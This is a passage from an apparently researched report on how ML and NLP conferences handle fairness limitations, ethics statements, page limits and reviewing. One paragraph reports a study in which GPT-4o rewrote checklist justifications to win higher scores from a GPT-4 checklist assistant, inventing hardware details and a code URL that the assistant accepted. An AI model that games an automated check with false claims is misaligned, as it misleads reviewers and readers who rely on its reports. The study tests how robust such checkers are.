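Two of the types come close to a fairness limitation. "Bias and fairness risks" covers systems that repeat stereotypes or work less well for some groups. "Dataset bias or imbalance" covers data with too few examples of certain groups, but also imbalances unrelated to people, such as too few examples of a rare grammatical form. Between 10 and 13 percent of the papers mention at least one of the two types, depending on how many mention both.

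That range could be too low because Thaeprasit and colleagues looked only at limitations sections, and authors at these conferences may discuss social effects in a separate ethics statement, as the team that expected its data to reinforce stereotypes did. Their largest category also includes some relevant admissions. In about 13 percent of the 2025 sections, researchers conceded that their study covered only one or a few languages, usually English. If a system works badly in Thai, it serves Thai speakers worse than other users. However, most of these researchers had not tested other languages, so they were disclosing that they did not know whether performance differed.

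The range could also be too high, since a vague sentence counts as much as a precise one. The labels are uncertain too. The researchers added "bias and fairness risks" to the list after they had coded their 150 test sections, so they have no accuracy figure for it. The human coders' agreement on dataset bias was only 0.48.

The other 87 to 90 percent of papers may not have a fairness limitation to disclose. Many papers on language processing describe tools that make no decisions about people. Measuring how many authors omit a fairness limitation would first require knowing how many papers have one.

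Thaeprasit and colleagues publish yearly trends only for the most common types of limitation, so it is unclear whether authors have become more willing to mention bias. They also compared research areas, using 6,742 papers. Papers on human-centred language processing mentioned societal and ethical risks almost six times as often as the average across areas would predict. But about 97 percent of the pairings of an area with a type of limitation showed no significant difference from the average, so researchers in very different areas report their limitations in much the same way.

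Of the papers written entirely by large-company staff, 3.4 percent mentioned bias and fairness risks, compared with 2.8 percent of papers with no author from a large company. This difference could easily be due to chance, so there was no clear sign that large companies were less open about fairness.

### How authors soften an admission

Thaeprasit and colleagues also examined what authors write just before and after admitting a limitation. They call it a "soft landing" when the admission leads straight into future work or an excuse, and a "preemptive buffer" when praise for the method's results comes just before the admission. One team, for instance, mentioned its method's "exciting performance" before warning that bias remained.

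Such sequences could arise by chance, because three-quarters of limitations sections include future work. The researchers therefore shuffled the passages within each section 2,000 times and compared the results with the real order. When a different kind of passage followed a limitation, it was about future work 40.2 percent of the time, compared with 32.8 percent in the shuffled versions. A statement of strong results came just before 23.3 percent of admissions that a method performed worse than its rivals, compared with an expected 9.1 percent.

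These differences don't prove that anyone meant to mislead. Authors naturally say what should happen next after describing a gap, and readers may want to know that a method works well overall before learning where it fails. The 90 sections from 2025 that contained no explicit limitation are more troubling. In those the researchers read, authors proposed extending the study in future without acknowledging that it was narrow. All 90 satisfied the mandate, though they made up only 1.4 percent of that year's sections.

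Counting a paper's disclosures can reveal little about its candour, as the face classifier shows. The paper could report that the model was tested only on photographs from the web, that it might be less accurate for underrepresented groups, or that it gets the gender wrong for 1 in 5 darker-skinned women and about 1 in 100 other people. Thaeprasit and colleagues' method would probably label the first disclosure as a limit of scope and the other two as bias and fairness risks. A count gives the second and third the same weight, although only the third would help a shop decide whether to buy the model.

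Measuring candour would require independent knowledge of what authors left out. Outside researchers could test published models on people whose demographic groups are known, then check whether the papers disclosed any differences they found between groups. In 2021, ethics reviewers at NeurIPS judged whether authors had adequately acknowledged ethical issues, but only in papers already flagged. The mandate got authors to write thousands of ordinary limitations sections, but we don't know how complete or frank they are.

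### Gaps in fairness research itself

Fairness researchers should be the most careful about reporting who is in their data. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) examined 142 papers on making automated decisions fair. The papers used 36 tabular datasets, such as records of loans or criminal cases, in 280 combinations of paper and dataset.

They first listed the characteristics that anti-discrimination laws and human rights agreements protect in various parts of the world. Religion appears in all of these laws and agreements but in none of the datasets. Three datasets recorded disability or health, and none of the papers used that information to test for unfairness. Privacy law explains some of this, since European rules restrict the use of data on religion and health. It can't explain why researchers also neglected wealth and social class, which the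 datasets contained more often. In many studies, income was what the model had to predict.

Researchers also removed small groups from the data they had. Many papers use records from COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. The records divide people into six racial categories. Of the 59 papers that explained how they had handled race, one kept all six categories, 38 discarded some and 20 merged some. Fifty-three of the 59 ended up with only two. Only the paper that kept all six had separate categories for Asian and Native American defendants.

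Researchers have a statistical reason to leave out very small groups, because their error rates can't be estimated precisely. If the face classifier makes 60 mistakes on 300 darker-skinned women, its true error rate for them is probably between about 16 and 25 percent. If a test set contains only ten people from some other group and the model gets two of them wrong, the estimate is also 20 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 56 percent. Simson and colleagues accept that this problem has no easy solution. They want researchers to report such figures with their uncertainty, because leaving the group out hides the question of how well the model works for it.

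Many papers did not include enough information for a reader to notice such choices. In half of the 262 prediction experiments, Simson and colleagues could not tell, or had to guess, which facts about people the model had used. Ten of the 22 papers that used a well-known German credit dataset reported taking each person's sex from it, although the dataset does not contain enough information to determine it.

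To find out how much these choices matter, Simson and colleagues used a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing records, which nine papers had prepared in seven different ways, for example by treating different age groups as the protected one. They trained 13 models on each version and ranked them by how well they predicted and, separately, by how evenly they treated the groups. They compared the rankings across versions using a correlation that is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.75 for predictive performance, so a model that predicted well on one version usually did on the others, but it was 0.04 for fairness. In one run, the second-fairest model on one version was the second-least fair on another.

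The papers in the main sample date from 2021 or earlier, but Simson and colleagues also checked some from 2023, including work on other kinds of data, and found largely the same habits. Their results should concern anyone drafting a fairness protocol. If a conference required authors to report a fairness measure but let them decide which groups to compare and whom to leave out, two teams acting in good faith could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

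## What researchers and committee members say about ethics rules

Counting disclosures can't explain why authors make so few, so several research teams have asked researchers directly, and one has also interviewed people who run conferences. The answers help explain why rules on fairness are scarce and how authors might respond to new ones.

### Important, but left until later

*That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 computer scientists about the unintended consequences of their research. The team emailed people at North American research universities whose work had led, or could lead, to systems for the general public. Half the participants were doctoral students or postdocs, and half were professors. Nine worked mainly in AI or related areas.

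All 20 researchers said that researchers should consider unintended consequences, but none did so proactively. Ten said they spent too little time on it, and four said they spent none. They thought about harm mainly when a form required it or after something had gone wrong. Eighteen had seen their own research have unintended consequences, and three described dropping a project or an idea.

Interviewees tend to give answers that make them look good, so their unanimous agreement that consequences matter is weak evidence that they believe it. Their admissions that they did nothing about those consequences are more believable because they are unflattering. The interviewers also tried to make such admissions easier by explaining that the topic was fairly new to computer science.

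Some participants assumed their review board would warn them. One thought the board eliminated "most of the foreseeable negative effects". But American boards are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying research, and Oxford's committee members struggled with wider effects even when they set out to discuss them. Other participants knew such warnings were not the board's job. Several believed research with good intentions was unlikely to do harm. One had worked on a computer vision project that made it "easier for the NSA to spy on people", and accepted this because it was partly why the project had funding.

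Many participants also lacked the time and skill to consider the social effects of their work. Doctoral students relied on their advisers, but some new professors felt just as unprepared. None of the 20 participants had used existing tools, such as decks of cards with questions about a technology's social effects. One professor complained that machine learning researchers could start a project and finish a paper within three months. Participants regarded impact statements as superficial, and one said that researchers think about them when they write the paper, not when they design the study.

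NeurIPS authors had reacted in much the same way to the compulsory impact statement of 2020. In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed 50 researchers, about three-quarters of whom had submitted papers that year. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." The survey was anonymous, which probably encouraged frankness. Abuhamad and Rheault recruited through email lists, chat groups and social media, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer.

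Most of those who had submitted papers spent less than two hours on the statement, and 84 percent wrote it without help from outside the team. More than three-quarters thought the statement had played no part in the decision on their paper, which was reasonable because NeurIPS had said it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement. The ICLR authors whom Nishi and colleagues interviewed likewise had little reason to change their research for a reviewer. But some respondents to the 2020 survey valued the exercise because it made them think, and 92 percent said examples would have helped them.

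### The people who build fair datasets

For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues interviewed 30 people who had each built at least one dataset meant to be fair. They contacted 204 people, of whom 95 did not reply, 51 declined and 28 did not qualify. Of the 30 participants, 23 worked at universities and 27 were in North America or Europe.

The researchers let participants define fairness for themselves. Some meant data that represented many kinds of people, while others also included fair pay for workers or free access to the finished dataset. One said the research literature contained more than two dozen definitions. Another said that race works differently in a South Asian country than in America, so studies of fairness there need different categories. A third doubted that anyone could measure fairness.

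Even a team that has settled on a definition may have trouble getting the data. The participants' experiences suggest that if the team with the face classifier tried to add more darker-skinned women from different countries, it might have to buy smartphones for the people taking the pictures. It might also want to know the backgrounds of the workers labelling the faces, but some countries prohibit such questions, and the companies that supply the workers may refuse to share the answers. One participant could not release a medical dataset because of French privacy law. Another spent two years downloading material by hand because the source did not allow automatic collection. A third offered medical experts $75 to $100 an hour to label data and still struggled to find any.

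Participants also felt that machine learning researchers gave them little credit for this work. One called data "a second-class citizen" in the field, where researchers get more recognition for a new model than for a careful dataset. NeurIPS has a track for datasets, but few other conferences prioritize such work. Participants were often unaware of published guidelines on fair data, perhaps because many of these had appeared at conferences outside machine learning.

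When guidance is voluntary, responsibility falls on the few researchers who already care about fairness. One participant had never heard colleagues discuss whether a dataset had to be fair. This is second-hand evidence, and people who have struggled to build a fair dataset may judge others harshly. But if the account is right, voluntary guidance puts conscientious teams at a disadvantage, because they spend time and money that their competitors save. A rule for everyone would reduce that disadvantage, although compliance would still take a larger share of a poorly funded team's budget.

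### How security conferences came to enforce a rule

Computer security researchers have more experience with compulsory ethics rules. Hantke and colleagues studied the field's four leading conferences: USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, CCS and NDSS. They read 99 calls for papers, 12 messages from program chairs, and 37 review forms that senior researchers shared with them.

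They also interviewed 20 people for an average of just over an hour each. Ten were senior researchers who had chaired a program committee, an ethics committee or a conference track. The team deliberately included some chairs who had changed the ethics procedures and some who had not. The other ten were junior researchers. To find them, the team picked papers at random from different research areas and invited one author of each, until it had covered nearly all the areas.

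In the 2000s, the program committees of security conferences were small enough to discuss every submission in one room. Members raised ethical concerns at these meetings, without a written procedure. USENIX Security included one sentence about ethics in its 2013 call for papers, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, NDSS and CCS had all mentioned the subject by 2017. USENIX Security and the IEEE symposium set up ethics committees in 2022, and NDSS now has one too. These committees examine papers that reviewers have flagged and advise the program chairs, much like the ethics reviewers at NeurIPS. CCS leaves this task to its track chairs.

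Five interviewees said procedures had become more formal because the conferences had grown so much. Nine cited the outcry over flawed code that University of Minnesota researchers submitted to Linux as a reason for the greater attention to ethics, though a senior researcher thought it had only sped up a change already under way.

USENIX Security went further for its 2025 conference and required an ethics section in every paper. It gave authors one extra page for both this section and a statement on open science. Authors also had to attest that they had considered the ethics of their research and believed the research was ethical. The conference did not require them to follow its ethics guidelines precisely, so they had a lot of freedom over what to write.

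Hantke and colleagues report that the new rule led to the rejection of over 20 percent of papers in the first of the year's two submission cycles. Most of these papers lacked the section, so the figure doesn't measure how many the conference judged unethical. *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security* (Doupé, 2025) quotes the program chairs' count of papers rejected for breaking any submission policy, including those on anonymity, formatting and open science. The chairs rejected 245 papers on these grounds in the first cycle and 105 in the second, out of 2,385 submissions in the year. It is unclear how many of these papers failed only because of the ethics section.

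If the 245 papers were more than 20 percent of the first cycle's submissions, that cycle had fewer than 1,225 submissions and the second had more than 1,160, so the second cycle's rejection rate was at most about 9 percent. Authors apparently learned the rules within months. Clearer instructions may have helped, since USENIX listed a separate ethics section, placed just before the references, among its main changes for the second cycle.

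### Compliance and resentment

More than half of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed said writing an ethics section helped them reflect on their work. One interviewee had thought more about ethics for USENIX Security than for any other conference. But a program chair said "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", mainly because of the automatic rejections. Six interviewees thought some kinds of work, such as cryptography research, did not need a detailed discussion of ethics.

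Two junior researchers described authors copying the section from other papers or having a language model write it. A senior researcher warned that stricter enforcement could encourage this, much as complicated password rules lead people to reuse passwords. Another saw thin sections as a temporary problem that reviewers could address in their comments. There were too few interviews to tell how common the practice is.

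The interviewees also complained about inconsistency. Half of them said that a conference's guidelines changed from year to year. USENIX Security did change its rules again for 2026. It moved the discussion of ethics to an appendix, warned that the chairs could reject papers for inadequate statements as well as missing ones, and told authors of accepted papers to analyse the effects on everyone with a stake in the research or justify a different approach. Rules also vary between conferences. One interviewee knew of a paper that one of the four had rejected on ethical grounds and another had accepted.

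A senior researcher partly blamed program chairs, saying that each wants to try something new and that they seldom evaluate the results. Interviewees rated the idea of a single ethics board for all four conferences 4.0 out of 5 on average, but doubted that anyone could organise or pay for it. They gave a higher average rating, 4.6, to adding outside ethics experts to the existing committees. The interviewers had asked them to ignore practical difficulties, so these scores overstate how much support the ideas would have in practice.

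Hantke and colleagues acknowledge that people who care about ethics were probably more willing to be interviewed, and that some may have said what they thought was expected. They also missed researchers who had never published at these conferences, some of whom may have been kept out by ethical objections to their work. The sample therefore probably leans towards people who support ethics rules, which makes their complaints about the rules more significant.

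The experience at USENIX Security suggests that a large conference can enforce a disclosure rule and that authors will quickly adapt to it. NeurIPS could reject papers that lack a fairness section, just as it rejects those that lack a checklist. Getting useful content is harder. The face classifier's authors could meet a demand for a fairness section by pasting in a paragraph saying that models may be less accurate for underrepresented groups, but if the conference demanded error rates for each group, they would have to run the test or invent the numbers. The warning about mere compliance is therefore a strong argument against requiring essays but a weaker one against requiring measurements.

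A universal rule also covers authors who see no ethical question in their work. One interviewee said the worst problems at security conferences came from papers whose authors didn't realise that ethics applied to them. The same is likely true of fairness problems.

### Why fairness protocols are scarce

No organisers of a deep learning conference were asked in these studies why they have so few binding rules on fairness. The interviews identify obstacles but don't show that these stopped anyone from writing a rule. Organisers' public statements are better evidence of their reasons, but they concern ethics rules in general and may leave out motives that would look bad.

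Such statements support three explanations. The first is the burden on authors. The 2021 NeurIPS program chairs wanted to place a "minimal burden" on them, and the dataset builders' experience shows that a demanding rule on data could be expensive. A rule about reporting results would usually cost less if the team already knew which group each person in its test data belonged to.

Organisers have also disagreed about whether conferences should regulate research at all. The same NeurIPS chairs saw ethics review as a way to educate authors rather than prohibit work. Researchers are divided too. Some of the researchers Do et al. interviewed had colleagues who thought scientists should leave social consequences to policymakers. The security researchers, however, generally agreed that conferences must be able to reject unethical papers.

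The 2022 NeurIPS ethics chairs gave differences in national law as a reason for avoiding strict rules. Some dataset builders also described real legal obstacles to collecting personal details, but a rule could exempt teams that face them.

The lack of an agreed measure of fairness is a more speculative explanation. The dataset builders' conflicting definitions and the experiment with a Portuguese bank's records show that the difficulty is real, but the organisers do not mention it in the statements quoted here. A conference could also avoid much of the dispute by asking for each group's error rates without deciding how large a gap is unfair, though it would still need a policy on which groups to compare.

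Many authors feel unqualified to discuss social effects. But in 2021 NeurIPS had more than enough ethics reviewers with expertise in fairness for the few papers flagged in that area, so any shortage of expertise is more likely to be among authors and technical reviewers. They would need less expertise to calculate separate error rates than to predict how a firm might use a model.

Yearly turnover among volunteer chairs is the most speculative of these explanations. It could make it hard to develop a technical rule that needs several years of testing. But the security conferences kept adding ethics rules even as their chairs changed, so turnover seems a better explanation for unstable rules than for missing ones.

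## How conference publishing affects the disclosure of limitations

Missing rules explain only part of what authors leave out of their papers. The preference for conferences that Parraga and colleagues noted may explain some of the rest, because page limits, hurried reviewers and fixed decision dates could each discourage authors from admitting that a model works badly for some people. But conferences can't be the whole explanation, since journals in other fields also publish many papers that don't mention limitations.

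### Why computer science prefers conferences

Computer science was a young field whose results went out of date quickly, and a conference could publish a paper within months when a journal might take years. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) points out that computer science conferences review whole manuscripts, while conferences in most fields review only abstracts. Acceptance at a selective computer science conference can therefore serve as a mark of quality. Once universities began to count papers from such conferences towards promotion, researchers had little reason to write a second version for a journal.

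Two 2009 essays in the magazine *Communications of the ACM* criticised computer science's reliance on conference publishing. Moshe Vardi, the magazine's editor, argued that program committees work under too much time pressure to referee papers carefully, and that few authors follow a conference paper with a fuller journal article. Lance Fortnow argued that the system had suited a young field but now encouraged short-term research driven by deadlines. He wanted journals to take over selecting papers. Neither essay was about fairness. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) later made a similar complaint about machine learning, arguing that the literature's fast pace let flawed work into conferences.

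Journal papers are still a small part of the field's main conferences. NeurIPS is presenting 88 of them in 2026, of which 64 come from Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), 16 from the Journal of Machine Learning Research and 8 from the Annals of Statistics. Its main track accepted 5,290 papers in 2025.

### Nine pages

The main text of a NeurIPS submission in 2026 may fill nine pages, including figures and tables. References, technical appendices and the paper checklist don't count. Authors may discuss possible harms anywhere in the paper, but NeurIPS doesn't let this discussion take the paper over the limit. A paragraph on fairness in the main text therefore takes space that could go to experiments that might persuade a reviewer.

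Russo (2021) writes in *Some Ethical Issues in the Review Process of Machine Learning Conferences* that authors move results into the appendix to make their papers more comprehensive than their rivals'. Reviewers get used to seeing more results and demand still more, although most tend not to review the appendix. Russo suggests limiting or abolishing appendices and sending longer work to journals. He does not measure how much material authors move, but about one in five of the NeurIPS 2021 papers that discussed social impact did so only in the appendix.

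Some authors say page limits constrain them. When Goldberg and colleagues gave authors automated advice on their checklists in 2024, 52 survey responses described problems with the tool. In five of these, authors said the advice was useful but they had no room to act on it. The advice covered all kinds of omissions, most of them unrelated to fairness.

Page limits do not seem to be the main obstacle to disclosure, because authors do not write much more when space is free. Most NeurIPS impact statements in 2020 were short, although they did not count towards the page limit, and most papers at the music conference ISMIR did not use the free extra page for ethics. The share of NeurIPS papers that discussed social impact fell sharply in 2021, when the conference moved the discussion inside the page limit. But NeurIPS also made the discussion optional that year, so it is impossible to tell how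 much of the fall was due to lack of space.

Disclosing a fairness limitation can take very little space. A paper on a face classifier, for example, can give the error rates for darker-skinned women and for everyone else in one sentence, and a full breakdown by several groups would fit in a small table. Page limits are a better excuse for leaving out a long discussion of who might misuse the model than for leaving out these error rates.

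NeurIPS allows accepted papers a tenth page in the final version. Reviewers have made their recommendations by then, so authors can add an awkward limitation with little risk. Comparing submitted papers with their final versions would be an easy way to find out whether limitations had been left out for lack of space or fear of reviewers, since an author with either reason should add them once the paper is accepted. An author who still leaves a limitation out probably never measured it or doesn't want readers to know about it.

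### Whether candour costs authors a place

For *REAL ML*, Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022) worked with 30 researchers to develop a set of exercises that help authors find and describe limitations. In interviews, 20 machine learning researchers each went through one of their own papers, looking for limitations they had missed. Six specialists from fields such as psychology and research ethics, all familiar with machine learning, commented on the exercises. Four more machine learning researchers tried a late version and answered a survey.

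Smith and colleagues found signs that machine learning researchers, like researchers in other fields, attach a stigma to disclosing limitations. They recruited their first group of participants through Twitter and acknowledge that the volunteers may have been unusually interested in the subject. These volunteers are probably more willing than most researchers to disclose limitations, so the stigma may be stronger in the field as a whole.

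NeurIPS has tried to reassure authors about disclosing limitations. In its 2024 checklist, which Goldberg and colleagues reproduce, it acknowledged that authors might fear "complete honesty about limitations" would give reviewers grounds for rejection. It warned that it might be worse if reviewers found a limitation the paper had not acknowledged, and promised to instruct reviewers not to penalise honesty. The 2026 handbook tells reviewers, in both the general advice and the review form, that they should generally reward authors for being open about limitations and possible harms.

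Under the same checklist, authors were supposed to discuss, "if applicable", how well their approach deals with privacy and fairness. Its example of limitations was a face recognition program limited by blurred images and poor lighting, so an author could follow the example without thinking about skin colour.

Reviewers can follow this instruction and still lower a paper's score for the weakness its authors disclose. Under the 2026 form, a paper with "limited evaluation" may deserve a borderline score, and only a "technically flawless" paper deserves the highest one. A reviewer who marks down the face classifier can honestly believe that the low score is for the gap between groups and not for the authors' honesty, but might never have known about the gap if the authors hadn't reported it. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* recommends that reviewers ask themselves whether they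 might have accepted the paper if its authors had done a worse job.

NeurIPS's warning about undisclosed limitations works only if reviewers are likely to find them. Suppose, for illustration, that disclosing a limitation lowers a paper's chance of acceptance by 5 percentage points, and that having a reviewer discover an undisclosed one lowers it by 20. Disclosure then improves the chance of acceptance only if the probability of discovery is above 5/20, or 25 percent. The 2021 NeurIPS experiment offers a rough guide to that probability. A paper that one committee flagged on ethical grounds had only about a 13 percent chance of a flag from the other. At that rate, staying silent would lower the chance of acceptance by an average of 2.6 points, about half the penalty for disclosure. The average penalty for silence would be higher if the limitation were a missing comparison with a rival method,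 because reviewers routinely look for those.

Reviewers find many ordinary weaknesses. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori, 2026) used a language model to extract limitations from 2,700 NeurIPS papers from 2022 and 2023 and from their public reviews. The papers stated six or seven limitations on average, and reviewers added another 10 to 12. Three graduate students checked 500 samples and agreed that the extracted limitations came from the texts. They did not check whether the reviewers were right, and the model counted any criticism as a limitation, so the figures don't show how many real faults authors concealed.

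The same data should reassure nervous authors somewhat, because they show that a paper can be accepted despite many known weaknesses. NeurIPS makes few rejected papers public. Paper Copilot's *nips statistics*, an unofficial count, lists 329 public rejected papers for those two years, compared with 5,889 accepted papers. Most of the 2,700 papers must therefore have been accepted despite a long list of reviewers' criticisms. The data don't show how reviewers treat a weakness they learn about from the author.

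No published study seems to have measured whether disclosing a limitation lowers a paper's score. Comparing the scores of papers with and without disclosures would not isolate the effect, because careful authors may both disclose more and do better research, and weak papers have more to disclose. A trial could give some reviewers a paper with its limitations paragraph and others the same paper without it. A trial with a similar design found that novice reviewers gave lower scores to a paper they believed another conference had rejected. NeurIPS is well placed to test disclosure this way, since its program chairs conduct randomised experiments on reviewing and a review board approves each of them, but the experiment planned for 2026 is about reviewers' use of language models.

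### More papers and newer reviewers

NeurIPS received 1,678 submissions in 2014, according to Paper Copilot. The official figures are 9,467 for 2020 and 21,575 for 2025. Al Azher and colleagues report that submissions to ICLR also rose, by 47 percent in 2024 and 61 percent in 2025, and cite work linking this growth to brief and vague reviews.

Conferences recruit more reviewers as they grow, so growth doesn't necessarily leave less time for each paper. NeurIPS had 20,518 reviewers and 1,663 area chairs in 2025. With four reviews per paper, each reviewer would have had about four papers, and each area chair had about 13. A volunteer with other work could review four papers in four weeks, though it would be a substantial job.

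Conferences can add reviewers more easily than they can find experienced ones. Russo reports that NeurIPS found 36 percent of its reviewers in 2016 by asking authors to nominate reviewers, and that about seven in ten of the new reviewers were doctoral students. The 2025 program chairs said they had relied more on area chairs who nominated themselves, many of them new to the role, and that existing reviewers might not be qualified to judge fast-growing topics such as language models. They also noticed reviewers raising their scores just to end a discussion with the authors, then criticising the paper in private or saying nothing.

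An inexperienced reviewer may not know that face classifiers often have unequal error rates, and so won't ask for them. A reviewer who is unsure what to criticise may also repeat the limitations the paper already lists, since those are the easiest faults to find. Both effects seem likely to me, but neither Russo nor the program chairs measured them. Journals also use volunteer reviewers, though their editors can wait longer for a suitable one.

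Competition for places did not increase over the same period. NeurIPS accepted 20 percent of submissions in 2020 and 24.5 percent in 2025. The 2025 program chairs said they had accepted well under the number of papers their venue could hold, so lack of space played almost no part in their decisions. About three in four papers are still rejected, but an author would be wrong to believe that reviewers must find reasons to reject that many.

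### A language model as checklist assistant

NeurIPS receives too many papers to expect volunteers to verify every checklist answer. In 2024 Goldberg and colleagues tested whether a language model could help authors check their own. Eight days before the abstract deadline, a NeurIPS blog post invited authors to try the tool. Participants uploaded a complete paper with its checklist. For each of the 15 questions, OpenAI's GPT-4 received the authors' answer, their justification, the conference's guidelines and the text of the paper, then wrote advice and gave a score. The tool showed the results to authors but not to reviewers or program chairs, marking answers green if the model raised no significant concerns and orange if it rated them as needing improvement.

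Authors completed 539 surveys when they registered and made 234 submissions covering 184 different papers. The model graded harshly, giving every submission at least 8 orange marks out of 15 and more than half of them 12 or 13.

After using the tool, 63 people answered a second survey. About 70 percent of them said they would change their paper or checklist. About 70 percent also found the advice useful, roughly 20 percentage points fewer than had expected to. Participation was voluntary, most users skipped the second survey, and there was no control group, so the trial cannot show that the tool improved any papers.

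The changes authors described were mostly to the checklist. Of the 35 responses that mentioned specific changes, 14 mentioned fuller justifications for checklist answers and six mentioned added details of experiments, data or computing. At most two mentioned a better discussion of limitations. Authors submitted 40 papers twice and rewrote at least one justification in 39 of them. More than half of the rewritten justifications were at least twice as long as the originals. The added length may reflect more thought or just padding.

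The tool's scores were least consistent on ethics. Goldberg and colleagues ran it several times on the same papers. For 14 of the questions, scores varied significantly less between runs on one paper than between different papers. The exception was the question on whether the research complied with the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, where scores seemed to vary about as much between runs as between papers. The code contains the conference's provisions on bias, so stable scores on this question would matter most for a fairness check.

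The researchers also tested how easily authors could deceive the checklist assistant. They had a second model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications in response to the assistant's feedback without changing the paper. GPT-4o had three attempts per paper, as the human users did, and kept the best-scoring version of each answer. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions, but some of the rewritten answers were false. The assistant accepted a description of computer hardware that appeared nowhere in the paper and a made-up web address for the code.

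A newer model than GPT-4 might make fewer mistakes and notice when a paper doesn't mention its hardware. But no model can tell from a paper alone whether the authors ran the test they describe. If the face classifier's authors reported an invented low error rate for darker-skinned women, a checker would need the classifier and the test photographs to catch them. An assistant like this is better suited to reminding honest authors to report a result they forgot, which it can do before the deadline and at little cost.

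### One decision and no editor

Suppose a reviewer asks for a face classifier's error rates by group. A journal editor can refuse to publish the paper until it includes them. At NeurIPS, the authors can provide the figures in a reply of up to 10,000 characters, but reviewers still base their recommendations on the original submission. NeurIPS says this rule spares authors from revising in a rush.

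The conference timetable also prevents program chairs from reconsidering decisions, whereas a journal with no meeting to organise could wait for authors to respond. In 2025, some authors complained that they had no chance to answer new objections from area chairs. The program chairs replied that giving everyone a fair opportunity to do so would add weeks to the process and derail conference planning, and that they could not revisit individual decisions.

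The clearest structural difference between conferences and journals is probably how they enforce revisions. NeurIPS expects authors to take account of the reviews in the final version of an accepted paper, but this is weaker than withholding publication until they do, as a journal can. If a paper is rejected, its authors can drop any concession they made when they submit it elsewhere, as many ICLR authors did.

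Conferences can require changes before publication, as journal editors do. NeurIPS did this in 2021 by accepting some papers conditionally, and the 2026 handbook lets an area chair ask for changes to the final version when a paper fails to discuss harmful uses. But there are few known cases of conferences using this power to address ethical problems. Journal editors don't always use it either, as the publication of Facebook's experiment on moods showed.

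### Papers that are public before review

Because NeurIPS allows preprints, readers may use a model for months before reviewers ask about its limitations, and those who download the first version may never see a later correction. Preprints also weaken anonymity because they can carry the authors' names. Russo cites a study that found a positive correlation between acceptance and preprints by highly cited authors, though it could not show that reviewers favoured famous names. If reviewers do favour them, unknown authors take a bigger risk when they disclose limitations.

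Preprints could also encourage disclosure. They have no page limit and don't have to satisfy reviewers, so an author worried about either could describe the model's failures fully in the preprint. I know of no study that has checked whether preprints disclose more than the published versions. Researchers who publish in journals also post preprints, and the study that tried to infer sexual orientation from faces caused controversy after a journal had accepted it but before the journal published it.

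### What journals do differently

TMLR shows how a machine learning journal can change the incentives to disclose limitations. It takes submissions all year, and its reviewers do not have to decide whether a result is important enough for a limited programme. They judge mainly whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested. Authors who admit that they tested only a few groups can satisfy the first criterion by narrowing their claims. TMLR expects an impact statement only where the work poses a real risk, and reviewers can ask for one that is missing. This is weaker than ICML's 2024 requirement, which covered every paper.

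Medical journals have more developed rules on reporting and have long used checklists, such as the one for randomised trials that Goldberg and colleagues mention as a forerunner of the NeurIPS checklist. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline, covers models that predict a patient's diagnosis or outcome. It says authors should describe what they did about fairness and report the model's performance with confidence intervals, including for important groups of patients. Conference rules leave out this measurement, though a conference could adopt the same item. The guideline works as a fairness protocol only if a journal refuses papers that don't comply.

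Journal articles often omit limitations too. Al Azher and colleagues cite a finding by John Ioannidis that only 17 percent of articles in leading journals mentioned limitations in the main text, and another that 27 percent of biomedical papers did not discuss them at all. The implied rates of omission, 83 and 27 percent, presumably differ because the samples and ways of counting differed, but both are higher than we would expect if conferences were the main cause of the problem. Smith and colleagues also cite a study in which only one of the 25 most-cited scientific journals encouraged authors to disclose limitations.

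Authors also fear rejection from journals. Smith and colleagues quote research on management journals that lists low acceptance rates and academic career incentives as reasons authors are reluctant to acknowledge limitations. They also quote a description from biomedicine of a "transparency threshold", beyond which researchers believe that more honesty sharply reduces their chances of publication. People attribute the same motives to NeurIPS authors.

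Disclosures are not reliably better in journals either. Drawing on earlier work on academic writing, Smith and colleagues describe three common ways of writing about limitations. Some authors confess their faults and ask reviewers to forgive them. Others mention a limitation only to dismiss it. The best explain how it affects their conclusions. *BAGELS* (2025), a study of how to extract and generate limitations automatically, cites similar evidence that authors who have to state limitations sometimes offer generic or irrelevant ones. Conference authors who soften an admission by praising their results are following an established academic habit.

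Hawkins and Mittelstadt's count of papers using crowd workers comes closest to a direct comparison of conferences and journals. CHI, a conference, did better than Springer's AI journals on every measure. Those journals were clearly ahead of NeurIPS only in describing who the workers were. That description matters for fairness because, to judge whether labels reflect one group's views, readers need to know who supplied them.

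Some of the pressure towards overclaiming comes from what machine learning researchers value. Smith and colleagues point to an analysis of highly cited papers from two major conferences, in which generality was the third most common value authors expressed. Researchers who want to present a method as general have a reason to say little about the people for whom it fails, wherever they publish. Machine learning venues also tend to prefer positive results. NeurIPS now recognises negative results as a type of contribution, though it says it will hold them to a high standard.

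### Comparing like with like

The best evidence on how conferences affect disclosure comes from changes to their rules. Thaeprasit and colleagues found that nearly every author complied when the main natural language processing conferences made a limitations section compulsory. ACL Rolling Review adopted the requirement in December 2023. These conferences still had deadlines, volunteer reviewers and preprints, so conference publishing doesn't prevent authors from writing about limitations. It may still affect what they admit, since a limitations section can be evasive.

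Almost all the evidence on how conferences and journals differ is correlational. Papers in TMLR and at NeurIPS differ in more than their reviewing. Authors with long proofs may prefer the journal, while those who want quick recognition may prefer the conference, and some journal papers are conference rejects. A higher rate of disclosure at one venue could simply reflect who submits there.

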